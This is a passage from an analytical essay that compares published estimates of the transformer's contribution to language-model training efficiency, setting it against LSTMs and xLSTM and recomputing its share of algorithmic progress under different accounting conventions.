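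The 20- to 50-fold estimate from Sanderson and colleagues also comes from translation. Its upper end depends on comparing the transformer with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are combined. Using an ensemble multiplies the training compute, often for a modest improvement, so this comparison makes the transformer look especially efficient.

At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues nearly agree with Ho and colleagues about the size of the gain. Ho and colleagues estimated 7.2 or 9.6 for language models. Gundlach and colleagues found 4.69 in the first version of their study and about 5.9 in their revised experiments. The first version called its gain much smaller than the 60-fold gain it attributed to Ho and colleagues, but that figure almost certainly refers to a 61-fold translation result, which Ho and colleagues mentioned only as an example of a compute-equivalent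 gain.

### The estimates side by side

| Source | Gain | Compute | Compared with | Total gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | 7.2 | 10²⁵ | Other published language models | 20,000 | 20% |
| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS | 9.6 | 10²⁵ | Other published language models | 20,000 | 23% |
| Hernandez and Brown | 61 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ (older system) | Seq2Seq, 2014 | 22,000* | 41% |
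| Hernandez and Brown | 9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ (older system) | GNMT, 2016 | 22,000* | 22% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 20–50 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ (transformer) | Earlier translation systems | 22,000* | 30–39% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 5.9 | about 10¹⁵ (transformer) | Plain LSTM | 7.9 | 86% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 scale | 352 | 1.3 × 10²² (transformer) | Plain LSTM | 3,360 | 72% |

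*The translation studies did not estimate a total for language models, so these rows borrow the 22,000-fold figure.

The smallest gain in the table has the largest share because its total covers only the few changes the researchers tested at that scale. The translation shares are the hardest to interpret because each is a gain in translation divided by a total for predicting text.

### Changing one convention at a time

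The 72% share is a useful starting point because its components are known. Each row below changes one choice and leaves the rest alone:

| Change | Transformer's gain and the total | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 352 of 3,360 | 72% |
| Use the historical estimate of the total | 352 of 22,000 | 59% |
| Add better data (3-fold) and tokenisers (1.6-fold) to the total | 352 of 16,000 | 61% |
| Use the transformer's gain at 2017 budgets | 77 of 3,360 | 53% |
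| Give the transformer the credit for Chinchilla scaling too | 1,309 of 3,360 | 88% |
| Fix the LSTM's budget instead of the transformer's | about 200 of 600 | 83% |
| Include a millionfold growth in compute in the total | 352 of 3.4 billion | 27% |

The second and third rows agree closely, which suggests that leaving data and tokenisers out of the total inflates the share by about ten percentage points. However, the factors for data and tokenisers are rough estimates from other studies.

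Using 2017 budgets follows the historical-order rule, so the later growth from 77 to 352 counts as a benefit of bigger training runs.

Fixing the LSTM's budget reduces the transformer's gain but raises its share of the total. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, an LSTM performs only as well as a much smaller transformer run, for which Kaplan scaling is almost ideal. Switching to Chinchilla scaling then contributes a factor of only about 1.15, so the total gain falls even more than the transformer's.

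The last row gives the share of all improvement instead of the share of algorithmic progress. For the 9.6-fold estimate, that share is 9%. Sanderson and colleagues blur this distinction when they cite 20% as the transformer's share of "language modeling improvements".

#### Dividing the small-scale gain

At small scale, the transformer's share depends mostly on how much of the 7.9-fold gain measured by Gundlach and colleagues is credited to the four later refinements. Crediting the refinements with their joint gain of 1.33 leaves the original transformer a factor of 5.9, or 86% of the total on a log scale. (Using the factor of 6.1 implied by the product of the separate gains makes it 88%.) Crediting them with 3.55, the product of their separate gains, leaves the transformer only 2.2, or 39%. This second calculation subtracts the whole overlap among the refinements from the transformer's share,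 although the transformer did not cause that overlap. Shrinking all the gains in proportion, as the researchers do in their breakdown, gives 59%.

The joint figure is better for dividing credit between the original architecture and everything that came later, because it comes from directly comparing the two designs. But the transformer's share is only 44% when the comparison uses individual runs instead of fitted curves.

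### What would have replaced the transformer?

All of these shares compare the transformer with systems that existed. They don't measure how much progress we owe to the transformer, because without it researchers would not have kept training the same LSTMs for years.

Converting each estimate into a delay shows the problem. Ho and colleagues equate the transformer's gain to nearly two years of algorithmic progress, but the pace they use includes the transformer's own contribution. Without that factor of 9.6, the remaining progress doubles efficiency about every 10 months, and making up the missing gain would take about 32 months.

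The same calculation with Gundlach and colleagues' figures gives a delay of about 29 years. Without the 352-fold gain, only a 9.5-fold improvement remains for the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, or one doubling every three and a half years. That delay isn't a credible forecast, since researchers improved transformers after 2017 because they were using them, and would otherwise have put that effort into something else. The 352-fold gain is a comparison with a fixed design, so it can't show how long the field would have taken to find a different one.

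In the preprint, Ho and colleagues directly estimated progress among non-transformers and found that these models doubled in efficiency every 8.8 months, nearly the same as the 8.4 months for all models. But the 95% range ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the data can't establish that non-transformers improved.

#### A redesigned LSTM

Newer recurrent designs provide better evidence about possible replacements. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a passage's tokens in parallel during training. The study covers 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, trained with between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs. The largest runs exceeded the 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs to which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate.

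The xLSTM models had a lower loss than dense transformers at every compute budget. The loss of compute-optimal models depended on the number of parameters in almost the same way for both architectures, but xLSTM needs less computation to combine information across tokens, so the same budget can train a larger model. Its advantage grew with context length because the computation needed for attention rises with the square of that length.

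The slopes of the two curves were also similar. At 22 tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.050 for transformers and 0.047 for xLSTM, and at 110 the exponents differed by only 0.001. Taken literally, the difference at 22 would about halve xLSTM's compute advantage from the bottom to the top of the roughly 30,000-fold range of budgets. On the curves of Gundlach and colleagues, the same growth in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage over a plain LSTM by about 30.

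This result depends on how Beck and colleagues counted FLOPs. The common 6ND formula leaves out the attention calculation itself, so they used a more detailed count. With 6ND, the two architectures would appear to use the same compute for equal N and D, and much of xLSTM's measured advantage could disappear.

The comparison also calls for caution because the researchers developed xLSTM themselves and trained both architectures with a recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM model. That recipe may have put the transformers at a disadvantage, but they were probably not badly trained, since the researchers tuned learning rates for selected model sizes and their rule for the best size of a transformer closely matched an independent study. The comparison also covers only loss, and average loss may not show how well a fixed-size memory handles tasks that require exact recall from a long text.

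Beck and colleagues cite broadly similar results for other designs. Xuyang Shen and colleagues found that several architectures whose computation grows linearly with context length scaled about as well as transformers. Michael Poli and colleagues found that hybrids of such designs with transformers could do better than transformers alone.

If xLSTM is the alternative, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain is slightly below 1 and its log share is about zero. That is a reasonable estimate of what the architecture contributes to training efficiency now, at least for dense models, but a poor one of what it contributed in 2018, when xLSTM did not exist. The xLSTM models also alternate their recurrent layers with feed-forward layers, as transformers do, and their developers could draw on years of experience with training large transformers. It is unclear whether anyone would have reached this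 design without that experience, or how soon.

The evidence makes it unlikely that only a transformer could have escaped the plain LSTM's shallow scaling curve. The transformer's unique contribution was probably to make that improvement available earlier. If so, its share depends on the study's end date. It could be very large in 2019 and small in a year when good substitutes would have been available anyway. For example, if the substitute available in 2023 had provided half of the 352-fold gain on a log scale, the transformer's share of the 3,360-fold total would fall from 72% to 36%.

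### What a FLOP count leaves out

A FLOP count is the same whether a chip performs operations in parallel or one after another, so it leaves out the gain from parallel training, which Sanderson and colleagues consider the transformer's key benefit.

Suppose an LSTM uses a tenth as much of a chip's capacity as a transformer does. This number is invented, and the true ratio depends on the hardware, batch size and software. Measured in chip-hours, the transformer's gain would then rise from 352-fold to 3,520-fold and the total gain from 3,360-fold to 33,600-fold, which would raise the transformer's log share from 72% to 78%. At small scale, where the original total gain is 7.9-fold, its share would rise from 86% to 93%.

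Developers can partly compensate by training an LSTM on many passages at once, but past a certain batch size, larger batches stop reducing the number of training steps, and more chips don't shorten the run. An LSTM run of 10²⁵ FLOPs might therefore be impractical even for a laboratory that could pay for the compute.

The transformer's parallel training is an advantage over the plain LSTM but not over xLSTM, so its share again depends on which alternative it is compared with. Training FLOPs also leave out the resources needed to run a trained model, and counting these can favour the recurrent design. Beck and colleagues found that, given a 16,000-token input, xLSTM produced its first token in 30% to 50% less time than a transformer of the same size.

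### Credit for making scale possible

If laboratories paid for larger runs because the transformer could be trained in parallel, some of the growth in compute is also due to the transformer. Ho and colleagues warn that their estimate may be too low for this reason. Their illustration of the historical trend shows training compute rising sharply around 2018 and 2019, soon after the transformer appeared. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but they connect the rise with a growing emphasis on scaling after GPT-2, and rising investment could have had a similar effect with another architecture.

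The table below shows the transformer's share of the total improvement, including the millionfold growth in compute, under three assumptions about how much compute would have grown without it:

| Growth in compute without the transformer | Share with a 9.6-fold gain | Share with a 352-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000-fold, as happened | 9% | 27% |
| 100,000-fold | 19% | 37% |
| 10,000-fold | 29% | 48% |

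Each tenfold reduction in compute adds about ten percentage points to the transformer's share, so the size of the reduction, which has not been measured, could matter as much as the dispute over the transformer's efficiency. The denominator has to include compute growth as well as the algorithmic gain, because the combined effect in the numerator includes part of that growth. Dividing by the algorithmic gain alone could give a share above 100%.

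The same growth also required faster chips, more money and software that spreads a model over thousands of processors. If each of these got credit for everything that would have been impossible without it, the shares would add up to far more than 100%, as they do under the removal rule.

### Matching the figure to the question

To measure what the transformer saved its first users, a historian should compare it with the best systems of the time. For translation, the 9-fold gain over GNMT is therefore more relevant than the 61-fold gain over Seq2Seq. For published language models, the 7.2- and 9.6-fold estimates compare transformers with other models of the same date, size and data, averaged over a wide range of scales.

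The 352-fold gain is a narrower measure of how much more compute a plain LSTM would have needed to match a transformer trained with Kaplan scaling at a 2023 budget. If the transformer uses Chinchilla scaling, the gain is 1,309-fold. These figures suit the question of whether compute alone could have produced modern language models from old architectures, though both rest on a very long extrapolation.

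A developer choosing an architecture today can ignore these conventions and compare transformers with xLSTM, state-space models and hybrids on the tasks that matter. A research funder deciding whether to look for a comparable advance needs to know how many years the transformer saved. The delays calculated above, 32 months and 29 years, are too far apart to answer that question. A better estimate would require evidence about how quickly the alternatives would have improved with as much research.
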